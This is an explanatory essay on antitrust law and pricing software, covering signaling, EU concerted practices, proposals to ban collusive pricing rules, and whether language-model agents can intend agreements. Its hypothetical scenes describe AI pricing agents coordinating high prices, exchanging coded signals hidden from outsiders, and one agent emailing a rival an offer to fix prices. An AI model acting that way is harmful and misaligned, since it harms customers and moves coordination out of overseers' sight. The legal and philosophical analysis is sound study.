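Firms can also communicate without words. Page's *Signaling and Agreement in Antitrust Law* divides their signals into three kinds. A conventional signal, such as a nod, has a meaning people in a culture already recognise. A prearranged signal looks harmless but has a meaning the parties have settled beforehand. For instance, two petrol stations might arrange that a price ending in eight-tenths of a cent, instead of the usual nine-tenths, means "I'll hold this price if you will". Rivals can make an express agreement with either of these kinds of signal, as they can with words.

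The third kind is an implicit signal, which has an ordinary meaning for the public and a further meaning for rivals. A shop that announces a price rise for next month informs its customers, but it also gives other shops time to decide whether to follow. Courts don't usually treat such an announcement as part of an agreement, because customers can use it to plan, but they may if it is aimed at rivals and useful to nobody else.

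Auctions provide some of the clearest examples. Page describes a German sale of ten blocks of radio spectrum in which every new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Firm A bid 20 million marks per megahertz for blocks 1 to 5, and an oddly precise 18.18 million for blocks 6 to 10. The lowest bid that could beat 18.18 was

18.18 × 1.1 = 19.998,

or almost exactly 20. Firm B bid 20 for blocks 6 to 10 and left blocks 1 to 5 alone. Neither bid again. Firm A's bids were real offers to the seller, but they also seem to have proposed that each firm take half the blocks at the same price.

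In US spectrum auctions, the bidder Mercury used the last three digits of some bids to identify other markets. A rival could infer from these digits that Mercury would leave it alone in one market if the rival stayed out of another. The government sued, and Mercury accepted a decree that barred it from using such codes. The auction authority later restricted the amounts firms could bid and hid the bidders' names.

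Airlines used a similar method on a larger scale. They published fares through a shared computer system, and in the early 1990s the US Justice Department alleged that they were using it to negotiate. An airline would propose a fare increase with a future starting date and footnote codes that linked it to fares on other routes. Rivals responded with their own proposals, and the airlines revised them until all the major carriers had filed the same increase with the same starting date. Travellers often couldn't book the proposed fares, so the filings were useful mainly to other airlines.

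The airlines settled, so no court decided whether they had made an agreement. The settlement still allowed an airline to put a fare on sale, see whether others matched it, and withdraw it if they didn't. Rivals could learn a lot from that too, but an airline that tested a higher price risked losing sales while the fare was in effect.

Statements to investors are harder to classify because investors have a legitimate interest in a company's plans. In 2008, Delta and AirTran discussed baggage fees on separate calls with financial analysts, and each allegedly knew that the other was monitoring its calls. AirTran said that it wanted to charge for a first checked bag but hadn't started because Delta hadn't. Less than two weeks later, Delta announced a $15 fee, and a week after that AirTran announced the same fee, effective the same day as Delta's. In 2010 a judge allowed a lawsuit over this to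 go ahead, deciding only that the allegations, if true, suggested an agreement.

A suit filed in California on 18 September 2026 raises the same problem about public statements. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), four paying AI subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the development of AI. They rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs say that each company was free to slow down by itself, but not to arrange it with its rivals. As of 23 September these allegations were untested, and the companies had not responded to requests for comment. The statements concern future conduct, and the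 other three executives replied to Amodei directly. But the statements were also addressed to governments and the public, and Amodei had asked the US government to mediate or permit talks about a slowdown. Saying "I agree" in response to an essay can also mean only that the speaker shares its opinion.

### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", a separate category for cooperation that falls short of an agreement. On Black's reading, firms can complete an agreement just by exchanging promises, but a concerted practice requires both communication and conduct that follows from it.

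The EU's Court of Justice explained the category in *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers. Each firm must decide its own policy independently. It may "adapt … intelligently" to what its competitors do or seem likely to do, which permits what the two petrol stations do. But it may not have direct or indirect contact with them if the object or effect is to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. The court was concerned with contact that removes the normal uncertainty about what a rival will do next.

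*Eturas* (2016) applied this to a message on a computer platform. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a common booking system called E-TURAS. In 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. An agency could still offer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the administrator and a number of agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

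The Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that an agency had taken part in a concerted practice if the agency knew the message's content. The agency could rebut the presumption by openly objecting, reporting the message to the authorities, or producing other evidence, such as proof that it had regularly given discounts above the cap. Since the agencies might not know who else had received the message, an objection to the administrator could be enough. But the presumption of innocence meant that proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough by itself to show that an agency had read it.

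*Eturas* resembles *Interstate Circuit* in that a common business partner put the same plan to competitors who never had to speak to each other. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had to change their contracts to take part, but an agency in *Eturas* could do so by reading a message and carrying on as before. Silence rarely counts as acceptance in contract law, but EU competition law can treat it as acquiescence because a firm that has learned of the plan will probably take it into account, and can easily say that it wants no part in it.

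Australia now has a similar division. Its criminal cartel offence requires a contract, arrangement or understanding, which courts have taken to mean a meeting of minds and not "a mere hope as to what might be done". A separate ban on concerted practices carries only civil penalties. Xiong and Crowe think that algorithms that signal to each other fall under the ban on concerted practices, and could fall under the cartel offence only with evidence of actual collusion in the market.

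### Do algorithms communicate?

In *Do Algorithms Communicate With Each Other*, Jedlicková (2021) applies the European approach to software. She distinguishes three ways rivals' algorithms could come to act in parallel. In the first, each collects data about the other's behaviour and predicts what it will do. She doesn't count this as communication, however accurate the predictions are. In the second, one algorithm can read another's parameters and so learn how it will set future prices. In the third, the algorithms learn to exchange messages, perhaps in a code that hides the messages from outsiders.

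She argues that competition law could treat the second and third as communication. EU law already covers indirect contact, and a disclosure by one firm can be enough if another acts on it. When an algorithm can read its rival's pricing rule, there is also much less uncertainty about what the rival will do, and reducing that uncertainty was the concern in *Suiker Unie*.

Her argument is more convincing for exchanged messages than for readable parameters. A firm that leaves its pricing code open to rivals may be inviting them to rely on it, but it may also have published the code for customers or simply failed to protect it. A rival that finds its way into unprotected code has obtained information without the first firm choosing to make contact. Page's question about public announcements could help separate these cases, since code that only competitors can read, and that gives customers nothing,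 looks much more like a message to competitors. Jedlicková notes that many platforms now keep their parameters closed, so rivals' algorithms will often be able to observe only each other's behaviour.

### Verdicts on Scenes A to C

The law applies to firms, and Hovenkamp says liability for algorithmic collusion depends on what the human participants agreed to do. If we treat the agents' conduct as their sellers' own, the law applies to the scenes as follows.

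**Scene A** is lawful in both the US and the EU. Agents that see only prices and profits are in much the same position as the petrol stations, and they do what *Suiker Unie* calls adapting intelligently. A price war after a price cut doesn't change this, because the threat of one is part of how tacit coordination works. If neither seller knows what its agent has learned, the parallelism may not even be conscious. The conduct would be unlawful if the sellers had chosen their agents' strategies together.

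The analysis of **Scene B** depends on how the night-time price move began and who knows about it. If the sellers arranged it in advance as a signal, they have an express agreement. Otherwise, they have at most an implicit one. The move resembles the airlines' unbookable fares, since hardly any customers see it and it costs almost nothing to make. But the airlines' filings specified fares, routes and dates, while a one-minute price move indicates only that something is about to happen. A US court might well find it too ambiguous to prove an agreement unless the sellers' staff had noticed the pattern and kept it going.

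If nobody has noticed the signals, an agent that has merely found a profitable habit does not meet Black's definition, which requires the leading agent to intend its rival to recognise what it is doing. EU law is more open to a claim, because contact can be unlawful for its effect as well as its object. But the presumption in *Eturas* applied only to agencies that knew of the message, so a court would have to decide whether an agent's response to a signal can stand in for its owner's knowledge.

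**Scene C** is an express agreement if the second agent answers "Yes" and both agents mean it. The violation is then complete, even if neither seller ever charges the agreed price. If the second agent secretly plans to undercut, there would be no conspiracy under the traditional rule, which requires two real commitments. The agent that made the offer in earnest could still be guilty under the Model Penal Code's approach. A court may also be reluctant to believe a seller who says it was lying, since members of real cartels often cheat on each other.

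If the second agent doesn't reply and keeps its price the same, a US plaintiff would need to show that the offer changed the agent's behavior. An agent that was already holding its price has an innocent explanation. If the second agent instead raised its price to the proposed figure, Page could call the offer and the increase together a tacit agreement. Under EU law, a seller that knew of the email and kept quiet might have to prove that it hadn't gone along with the plan. Even a rejected offer can be illegal in the US, because the Federal Trade Commission treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition under a different statute, which doesn't require an agreement.

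## Proposals to judge coordination without asking for an agreement

A driver pays the same for petrol whether two station owners fixed the price by phone or reached it by watching each other's signs. Some lawyers and economists would therefore ask what keeps the price high, and whether a court could stop it without doing more harm than good, rather than whether there was an agreement. This view is older than pricing software, but software has given its supporters new arguments, because investigators can inspect a program and experiment on it.

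### Turner against Posner

Turner and Posner disagreed mainly about what a court could do, and less about the word "agreement". As Sethi recounts in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), Turner accepted in 1962 that rivals can express agreement through their actions, and he saw no linguistic reason to exclude sellers who follow each other's prices. He objected that these sellers behave like any others. Suppose a seller cuts its price and doubles its sales at its rivals' expense. If it has 99 rivals of the same size, each loses about 1% of its sales and may not notice, but if it has only two, each loses half and has to respond. A seller with two rivals must therefore consider their reactions, just as it considers its costs. In Turner's view, it is still only charging the most profitable price given all the facts.

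Petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard made a similar point when they were sued over pricing that they admitted was "cooperative". They argued that they could not be expected to stop posting their prices, and the court agreed.

Posner argued in 1969 that the law could reach such sellers. If someone advertises $10 for the return of a lost dog, whoever brings the dog back accepts the offer by acting on it. Similarly, Posner said, a seller that restricts its output makes its rivals an offer, which they accept by restricting theirs. The analogy is imperfect because the seller, unlike the advertiser, hasn't promised to keep its side of the bargain. But Posner was mainly concerned with rivals who stop competing and charge a monopoly price, which they can do without speaking to each other.

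The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow later revived the argument. According to Gal (2019), in *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements*, Kaplow makes a convincing case that the line between express and tacit collusion is blurry and that drawing it doesn't serve the public. Kaplow also describes a "paradox of proof", in which courts are least likely to find an agreement in the markets where high prices are most likely, because firms that can coordinate easily have less need to talk.

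Kaplow would make penalties heavy enough that firms set prices as if they would never meet again. In the earlier example of two sellers, undercutting earned 22 for one period and holding the high price earned 15, so sellers who ignored the future would compete. Gal doubts that firms could tell what such a rule prohibited, or that courts could easily apply it. Posner cited the same problems when he changed his mind in 2014.

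Turner proposed that a firm could be liable simply for adopting a practice that makes coordination easier. Courts never adopted his proposal, but the proposals for software have much in common with it.

### Harrington's ban on certain pricing rules

The economist Joseph Harrington imagines two booksellers whose managers each buy a learning program to set prices. Neither manager knows about the other's purchase or understands how the programs work. Profits dip at first, then prices and profits both rise. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018), he argues that the booksellers haven't violated section 1 of the Sherman Act because the managers acted independently and didn't foresee the result, so there was no meeting of minds. He also doubts that a court would accept that the programs themselves had reached an understanding.

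This argument covers Scene A, where the agents see only prices and profits. It assumes that the programs use ordinary market information, and Harrington thinks programs that coordinated through arbitrary messages would break the law. Scene B is therefore less clear, because the night-time price move has almost nothing to do with selling.

Harrington defines collusion without mentioning agreement, so that the law can reach the booksellers. Under this definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a rival for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from that price. One firm's strategy can cause another to charge more even if nobody at either firm intends this or knows about it. Harrington doesn't count high prices alone as collusion. For example, a program may overcharge because it leaves rivals' prices out of its calculations and so estimates demand badly, but no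 reward or punishment supports that price.

Harrington argues that courts ask for evidence of communication because they can't see managers' strategies. Competing firms seldom have a good reason to tell each other their prices privately, so when they do, it is a clue to their managers' strategies. A program's strategy, however, can in principle be inspected. Harrington therefore proposes to prohibit certain pricing rules outright. Investigators would look for a prohibited rule by reading the program's code, or by feeding the program market data and recording the prices it sets.

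Deciding which rules to prohibit is difficult. Harrington suggests assessing a possible ban by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that it catches a collusive rule divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pricing programs use collusive rules, and that a ban catches 90% of these and 10% of the other 900. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, but the ban would catch 90 collusive programs and 90 competitive ones, so half the firms it caught would have done nothing wrong.

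Harrington is hopeful that a ban could do better than this. Pricing programs help firms estimate demand, find the best price, adjust it quickly and tailor it to individual customers. None of these benefits depends on influencing what rivals will charge in future. One rule that might be banned is matching a rival's price, although firms could still arrive at identical prices in other ways. To find other candidates, he would run learning programs in simulated markets and compare the rules that emerge when prices are high with those that emerge when prices are competitive. He would then repeat the simulations with the suspect rules banned. He says it is an open question whether the approach is practical.

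### Gal's avoidable acts

Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa, stays closer to existing law. She asks when the use of an algorithm could be a plus factor, the kind of evidence from which a court may infer an agreement. She thinks a firm's legal position shouldn't change if it merely automates a pricing formula it has lawfully used for years and this doesn't make coordination easier. The problem arises when the program does make coordination easier, for instance by detecting price cuts faster or showing rivals how it will respond.

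She proposes three questions:

1. Does the algorithm make it significantly easier to reach or maintain prices that are jointly profitable for the sellers? If not, it is lawful.
2. Is there a neutral or procompetitive reason to use it? If not, it is unlawful.
3. Do the benefits outweigh the harm from coordination, and do they depend on the feature that causes it? The algorithm is lawful only if both are true.

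The third question matters because a program has many functions. A firm may need software to forecast demand but not the part that responds to a rival's price cut.

Gal also lists five practices that should prompt an investigation when prices are high and move in parallel:

- sellers knowingly use similar algorithms although better ones are available;
- they knowingly rely on similar data although better data exist;
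- they train their programs on similar examples although better examples are available;
- they make their algorithms or data easier for rivals to observe, and the rivals take steps to observe them;
- they lock an algorithm so that it is hard to change, which makes its threats more believable.

People choose to do all of these things, and Gal thinks none of them is likely to be necessary for competition. But it can be hard to say which algorithm is "better". In a lawsuit over health insurers' use of a common pricing firm, MultiPlan, the plaintiffs argued that the insurers had passed over cheaper alternatives. According to Sethi, the court found this argument the least convincing of their plus factors.

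The list would also miss many instances of Scene A. Two sellers could each choose the best program available, train it on the best data and keep it secret, and still end up with high prices. Gal accepts that current law will leave out many harmful cases. She suggests it may be time to consider prohibiting conduct that tends to harm competition and has no offsetting benefit, even if it isn't an agreement in the traditional sense.

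### Sethi's argument from proof and remedy

Sethi thinks the Sherman Act already covers these cases. Section 1 requires concerted action and an unreasonable restraint of trade. In Sethi's view, tacit collusion counts as concerted action, and courts tolerate it for two practical reasons. First, it is hard to prove, because prices that move together may only reflect a rise in everyone's costs. Second, it is hard to remedy, because a court would have to set prices itself or stop firms from publishing them.

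Sethi argues that neither reason applies to pricing algorithms. Experts can examine a program to see whether it rewards and punishes rivals, and a court can order a firm to change the program while leaving it free to set and publish its own prices. Using a collusive algorithm is then the avoidable extra step that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement. Sethi would let firms defend a program by showing its benefits, but expects most such defences to fail because a firm could get the same benefits without the collusive features.

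This view conflicts with a test proposed in 2017 by Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and asking whether Bob would be breaking the law. Under this test, if Bob can legally watch and respond to a rival's prices, so can a program. In a related analogy, no court would ban binoculars because two petrol station owners used them to read each other's signs. Sethi replies that binoculars only help an owner see prices, whereas an algorithm contains the rule for responding to them. A court can prohibit a harmful rule and still allow useful ones.

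Sethi proposes a different test and remedy for each of three scenarios named by the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

| Scenario | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable Agent: programmers write the pricing rules | Read the code for rules that tie the price to a rival's behaviour | Switch off or delete the program |
| Digital Eye: the program learns its own strategy | Run a copy in a simulated market, make a rival cut its price, and see whether the program punishes it | Limit the program's memory of rivals' prices, or penalise collusive strategies in training |
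| Hub-and-Spoke: rivals use the same supplier's program | Check whether users' average price rises as more firms adopt the program, allowing for other influences on prices | Bar the firms from continuing to use that supplier |

The first remedy is clearly feasible, since Amazon switched off Project Nessie, a pricing program that the FTC has challenged, several times while regulators were investigating the company. The third test comes from later work by Harrington and is based on the reasoning that a supplier with few users can't raise its users' prices much without driving away their customers, but gains market power as more of their rivals sign up.

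### Can the tests separate collusion from competition?

A competitive seller also responds to its rivals. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 100 − 2p + r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. If it takes the rival's price as given, its profit, p(100 − 2p + r), is highest when

p = (100 + r)/4.

It should charge 40 if the rival charges 60, and 35 if the rival charges 40. A program that uses this formula will follow its rival's price up and down without trying to influence it. Finding that a program's price depends on a rival's is therefore not enough to show collusion.

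Sethi nevertheless regards a rule such as "charge 0.998 times the rival's price" as unambiguously collusive, because it rewards price increases and instantly punishes cuts. But a discount shop that always wanted to be slightly cheaper could use the same rule, and Sethi also calls watching rivals in order to respond aggressively "the essence of competition". A defender of the test could say that the shop's motives are irrelevant if its rule makes price cuts pointless for everyone else. But whether the rule has that effect depends on the market, so an expert couldn't tell by reading the code.

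The simulation test could be wrong in both directions. Programs that punish price cuts could fail it even when the punishment isn't what keeps prices high, as in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiments. A seller that ignores its rival, like the one Collina and her colleagues studied, might pass, although prices can rise in that case too. Harrington could accept this second result, since he defines collusion by reward and punishment. It is harder to accept for anyone who objects to looking for an agreement because customers are harmed whether or not there is one.

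There are practical difficulties too. Harrington points out that investigators may be able to test a program under only a small share of the possible market conditions, and that the program may have changed since it set the suspicious prices. To test a language-model agent, investigators would also need the record of past events it was working from.

Limiting a program's memory may not work unless the limit is very strict. Sethi would prohibit a learning program from using rivals' past prices but let it respond to "current or recent" ones. The standard Q-learning agents remember only the previous period's prices, which is enough for them to learn to punish a price cut.

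Users' prices can rise with adoption even if the program isn't coordinating them, contrary to what Sethi says. Suppose two sellers each charge 30 by guesswork, and a program applies the formula above. If one seller adopts it, that seller will charge (100 + 30)/4 = 32.50. If both adopt it, each will end up charging about 33.33, where each price is the best response to the other. The average price among users has risen from 32.50 to about 33.33, although the program has only helped each seller respond to the other's price. A rise alone therefore doesn't prove coordination, though a much larger one would be better evidence of it.

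### Blame without a choice to cooperate

Under a rule against agreements, the advice to managers is fairly simple: they should not discuss prices with competitors. Advising them on what their software may learn is harder. Gal borrows the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda's rule of thumb that a court should be able to tell firms what not to do in fewer than 20 words. Harrington thinks a well-defined test would help, because firms could have their programs check themselves regularly for prohibited rules.

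Without the requirement of an agreement, the law would also lose the moral distinction between price fixers, who choose to work together against their customers, and sellers like Harrington's booksellers, who made no such choice. Sethi regards the lack of such a choice as a reason to deter carelessness. Firms already answer for what their employees do, which is why they train and supervise them, and Sethi thinks they should answer for their programs too. Gal similarly says that programmers' failure to prevent a program from coordinating should count if they could have prevented it.

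Sethi also argues that US competition law is concerned with economic effects and has never treated agreement as wrong in itself. In *Copperweld* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire under section 1, whatever they agree, because they were never independent competitors. This shows that an agreement in the ordinary sense isn't always enough for liability, but it doesn't show that liability is possible without one.

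Hovenkamp takes an intermediate position. He ties liability to what the human participants agreed to do, but Sethi quotes him as writing in 2010 that establishing an agreement is less about a "meeting of the minds" in the contract sense than about whether the law should suppress the behaviour. In a 2026 working paper, Hovenkamp and Thibault Schrepel add that people are responsible for both the instructions they give and the consequences they could reasonably anticipate. On that approach, a seller that knew its program punished price cuts and left it running would bear more responsibility than either bookseller.

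Intent can matter even under laws that don't require an agreement. In 2024 a judge allowed the FTC's claim about Amazon's Project Nessie to proceed under the FTC Act, relying on allegations that Amazon had meant to harm competition. Sethi thinks the FTC wouldn't need to show such intent if courts recognised programs like Nessie as tacit agreements.

One compromise is to separate correction from punishment. A court could order a firm to retrain a program without finding that anyone conspired, just as a regulator can recall a dangerous product whose maker meant no harm. The case for dropping the agreement requirement is much stronger for such orders than for prison sentences.

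### Defining collusion by harm

Computer scientists face a similar choice when they define collusion between learning agents. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023) defines collusion by its benefit to the colluders and its harm to others, without reference to secrecy or intention. A definition without intention is convenient for studying Q-learning agents, whose rewards are easy to measure. Later authors have restored some of what the paper leaves out.

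Benefit and harm, however, have to be measured against some alternative. Two bakers who each improve their bread may both gain at the expense of a third, and nobody would call that collusion. To exclude this case, a definition has to specify what the bakers should have done instead or require some connection between their actions. Harrington's definition requires a connection, because each firm's strategy must reward or punish the other firm.

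Harm is an even poorer guide to whether agents have communicated. In Scene A, customers may pay high prices even though neither agent has sent a message. In Scene C, one agent may email an offer that the other understands and rejects, which is communication even if prices never change. If the night-time price move in Scene B came before a joint price *cut*, customers would benefit, but the move would be just as much a signal as before.

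## Whether AI agents have the intentions these tests look for

In Scene C, one seller's agent emails an offer to hold its price, and the other agent may answer "Yes". Grice's account of communication, Bratman's account of agreement and the traditional rule in conspiracy law all require intentions, while contract law's objective test mostly does not. Much of the disagreement about Scene C therefore depends on whether a language-model agent can intend anything.

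### The argument that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the email doesn't even contain meaningful sentences. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. In one, Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what she said is nevertheless false, because she meant the animal. They then extend the point to all words, arguing that a string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages and that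 only the speaker's intentions determine which language's conventions apply.

People rarely think about conventions when they talk, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that they can still have the required intentions implicitly. For example, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If the first concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

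They give several reasons for the second premise. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into short pieces called tokens and gives each a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the club. Nothing in the numbers marks them as language, since the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans. Developers also train the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

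Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn a great deal from chatbots. They compare the text to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out Sita's sentence. A passer-by could read it, but only by pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call this "ersatz" meaning. On this view, the two agents in Scene C would have told each other nothing, but a judge could presumably still apply the objective test by reading their emails in this way, because the test depends on how a reasonable reader would take the words.

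The second premise is weaker. What developers reward in training doesn't determine what a system ends up doing or representing. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people intend many other things. The point about "bat" also applies only to the first step of processing, before the model takes the surrounding words into account.

### Meaningful sentences that nobody means

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as a puzzle. Three claims each seem plausible, but they can't all be true:

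- chatbots produce meaningful text;
- text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions;
- chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false, so the sentence has a meaning even though the contestant never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

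Stone and Stojnić hold that a string of letters is a word because of how it was produced. People pick words from a mental store by an automatic process that sometimes goes wrong, and each word traces back through earlier speakers to whoever introduced it. Language models pick up words from human text, so their words have the same history. The models also learn to represent "racket" differently depending on whether the surrounding words are about tennis or noise, which answers the objection about "bat". Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output we can treat as chess moves although the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

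They describe meaning as "a low bar" and say that meaningful text doesn't require the abilities needed for communication. They don't claim that a chatbot itself means or asserts anything. So the email in Scene C could contain a meaningful offer in English without either agent communicating with the other. Millikan's theory also leaves the question of intention open. It says that words have functions that explain why people keep using them, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if a model's words have such functions, this doesn't show that the model uses them intentionally.

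The meaning of new words is harder to explain by their history. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that a model's text can inherit its meaning from human text, but see new names as a challenge to it. In one example, GPT-4 had to rename a real historical figure and wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life story matched Robespierre's. Nobody had used that name for him before, so they suggest that it could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply that the text would still be about Robespierre even if a person had written it while thinking of another revolutionary and misremembering the facts.

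Pricing agents might also invent words, such as "Starlight" for a price rise. That meaning couldn't come from human text, but Stone and Stojnić could trace it to the circumstances in which the agents introduced the word. On an intention-based account, the word would mean a price rise only if the agents intended it to.

### Objectives, and speaking for someone else

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) keep much of Grice's approach but replace intentions with objectives, an idea they take from the philosopher David Armstrong. Some kinds of intention seem to involve consciousness, but a system could have an objective without being conscious.

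Having an objective takes more than having a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, because it keeps adjusting its movements until it has finished. To have the objective of putting a marble in a bowl, a machine must represent the marble as something to be put there, and that representation must guide what it does. It must also be able to tell marbles from dice and infer that a marble in the bowl isn't in the cup. A language-model agent is a much better candidate for having objectives than a vacuum cleaner is. It can write "keep the price at $2.50" and work out that charging $2.40 would depart from that plan. But the written plan is evidence of an objective only if it helps to explain the prices the agent then charges.

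Green and Michel also think a machine can speak on behalf of someone else. They imagine a police robot that stops speeding drivers, asks them for an explanation and decides whether to fine them. The police department has already committed itself to penalising speeders, and the robot acts on that commitment. The robot is like a tax official writing to a taxpayer on behalf of the state of Missouri. In their view, such a proxy doesn't need the full set of intentions that Grice described, as long as it stays within the commitments of whoever it represents.

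The proviso matters in Scene C. If a seller tells its agent to arrange a price with the rival, the email can be the seller's own offer. If the seller only tells the agent to maximise profit, the seller has made no commitment for the email to express. Under UNCITRAL's model law, the email would still count as the seller's act, but that doesn't show that the seller meant anything by it.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's text can be meaningful, and true or false, because of the intentions of the model's designers. This explanation works well for a railway sign, whose designers decided what each message would tell passengers. Stone and Stojnić object that no engineer decides what a chatbot will say in a particular conversation.

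*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that proxy accounts can't always identify someone who is responsible for what a chatbot says. The chatbot then seems the best candidate, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader idea of responsibility. *AI assertion* sets a related requirement, that an agent can assert something only if those it deals with can sanction it. A rival can punish a pricing agent by cutting its own price, but a price cut that only reduces the agent's profit may not be a way of holding the agent to its word.

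Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. An agent that corrects a price after a customer points out a mistake is responding to a norm. It owns the norm only if it treats what it says as a commitment that others can hold it to. Leighton thinks that language models already respond to norms but lack the capacity to own them. If so, they could take part in a conversation about prices but couldn't make an agreement in Gilbert's sense, which requires the parties to be answerable to each other.

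### Intentions that help to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. For example, someone playing against a chess computer does better to assume that it wants to win than to study its circuits. On this view, we don't need to find something inside the machine that resembles a human intention.

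Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one can predict what models do by treating them as having beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the models had to forecast. Each case came with 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to infer a single number for how strongly the model believed, say, that the patient was ill, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

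For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. The strongest models were also more consistent when the same choice was presented in different forms. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third. Weaker models often required a higher chance before acting when the choice was presented as a bet than when the instructions told them to act above one third. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

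These results better support describing the models as having beliefs than as having intentions. The researchers told the models what to aim for, and each decision was separate, so no model had to form a plan and stick to it. A similar test for intention could check whether assuming that an agent intends to hold its price helps predict what it will charge next week, or how it will answer a customer who asks for a discount. The assumption would have to predict these better than the agent's past prices do.

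The study also raises the question of who has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So if an agent emails an offer on Monday and sets its price on Tuesday, it may not see the deal the same way on both days, even if it runs on the same model. It may need a record of Monday's reasoning.

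### Do models reason about speakers and listeners?

In Grice's account, a speaker relies on the listener to work out what the speaker intends. One way to study whether language models connect what a speaker says with what the speaker has in mind is to use a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without my knowing. But it would be absurd for me to assert it, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it.

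Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of this kind, based on 200 statements. In one version, a speaker called Robin sincerely asserts, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In another, a teacher has asked Robin to read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin needn't believe that the gate is closed. The models had to judge whether what Robin said made sense. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of "Yes" answers was in the worksheet version.

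| What Robin says | With written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary sentence, such as "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The worksheet made much more difference to the sentence that Robin was partly reading out, so most of the models were responding to what Robin was doing with the words as well as to their form.

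A second experiment tested how the models reached such judgements. The researchers described 12 situations that Robin might be in, and each model rated how likely Robin would be to say various sentences in each. In a separate task, each model was given a sentence and rated which situations Robin might be in. A listener who reasons about the speaker should accept only the situations in which that speaker would say the sentence. For Moore's sentence, the two sets of answers matched fully in only four of 24 tests, which covered each model with and without written reasoning. When the models reasoned in writing, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out when rating what Robin would say, depending on the model family. Some models named Moore in most of their reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling a known puzzle.

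This is evidence that these models don't interpret Moore's sentence by reasoning about the speaker, but much weaker evidence that they lack intentions. The questions were all about Robin, so no model had to assert anything for itself. Someone who has memorised the rules of etiquette can still intend to be polite, and a model that has memorised a rule about assertion might still intend to persuade a rival. Some of Grice's defenders accept that people may not follow his steps either. The researchers also caution that larger commercial models might do better, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

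Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used a simple statistical tool to detect, from the internal activity of six models, whether a person sharing some work wanted recognition or an evaluation. All six models contained this information, but by default three of them didn't act on it. For example, they might criticise the code of someone who only wanted to show off a finished project. An agent that receives the email in Scene C may similarly register that the sender is proposing a deal. This is relevant to the listener's side of Grice's account, but it doesn't show that the sender intended to propose a deal.

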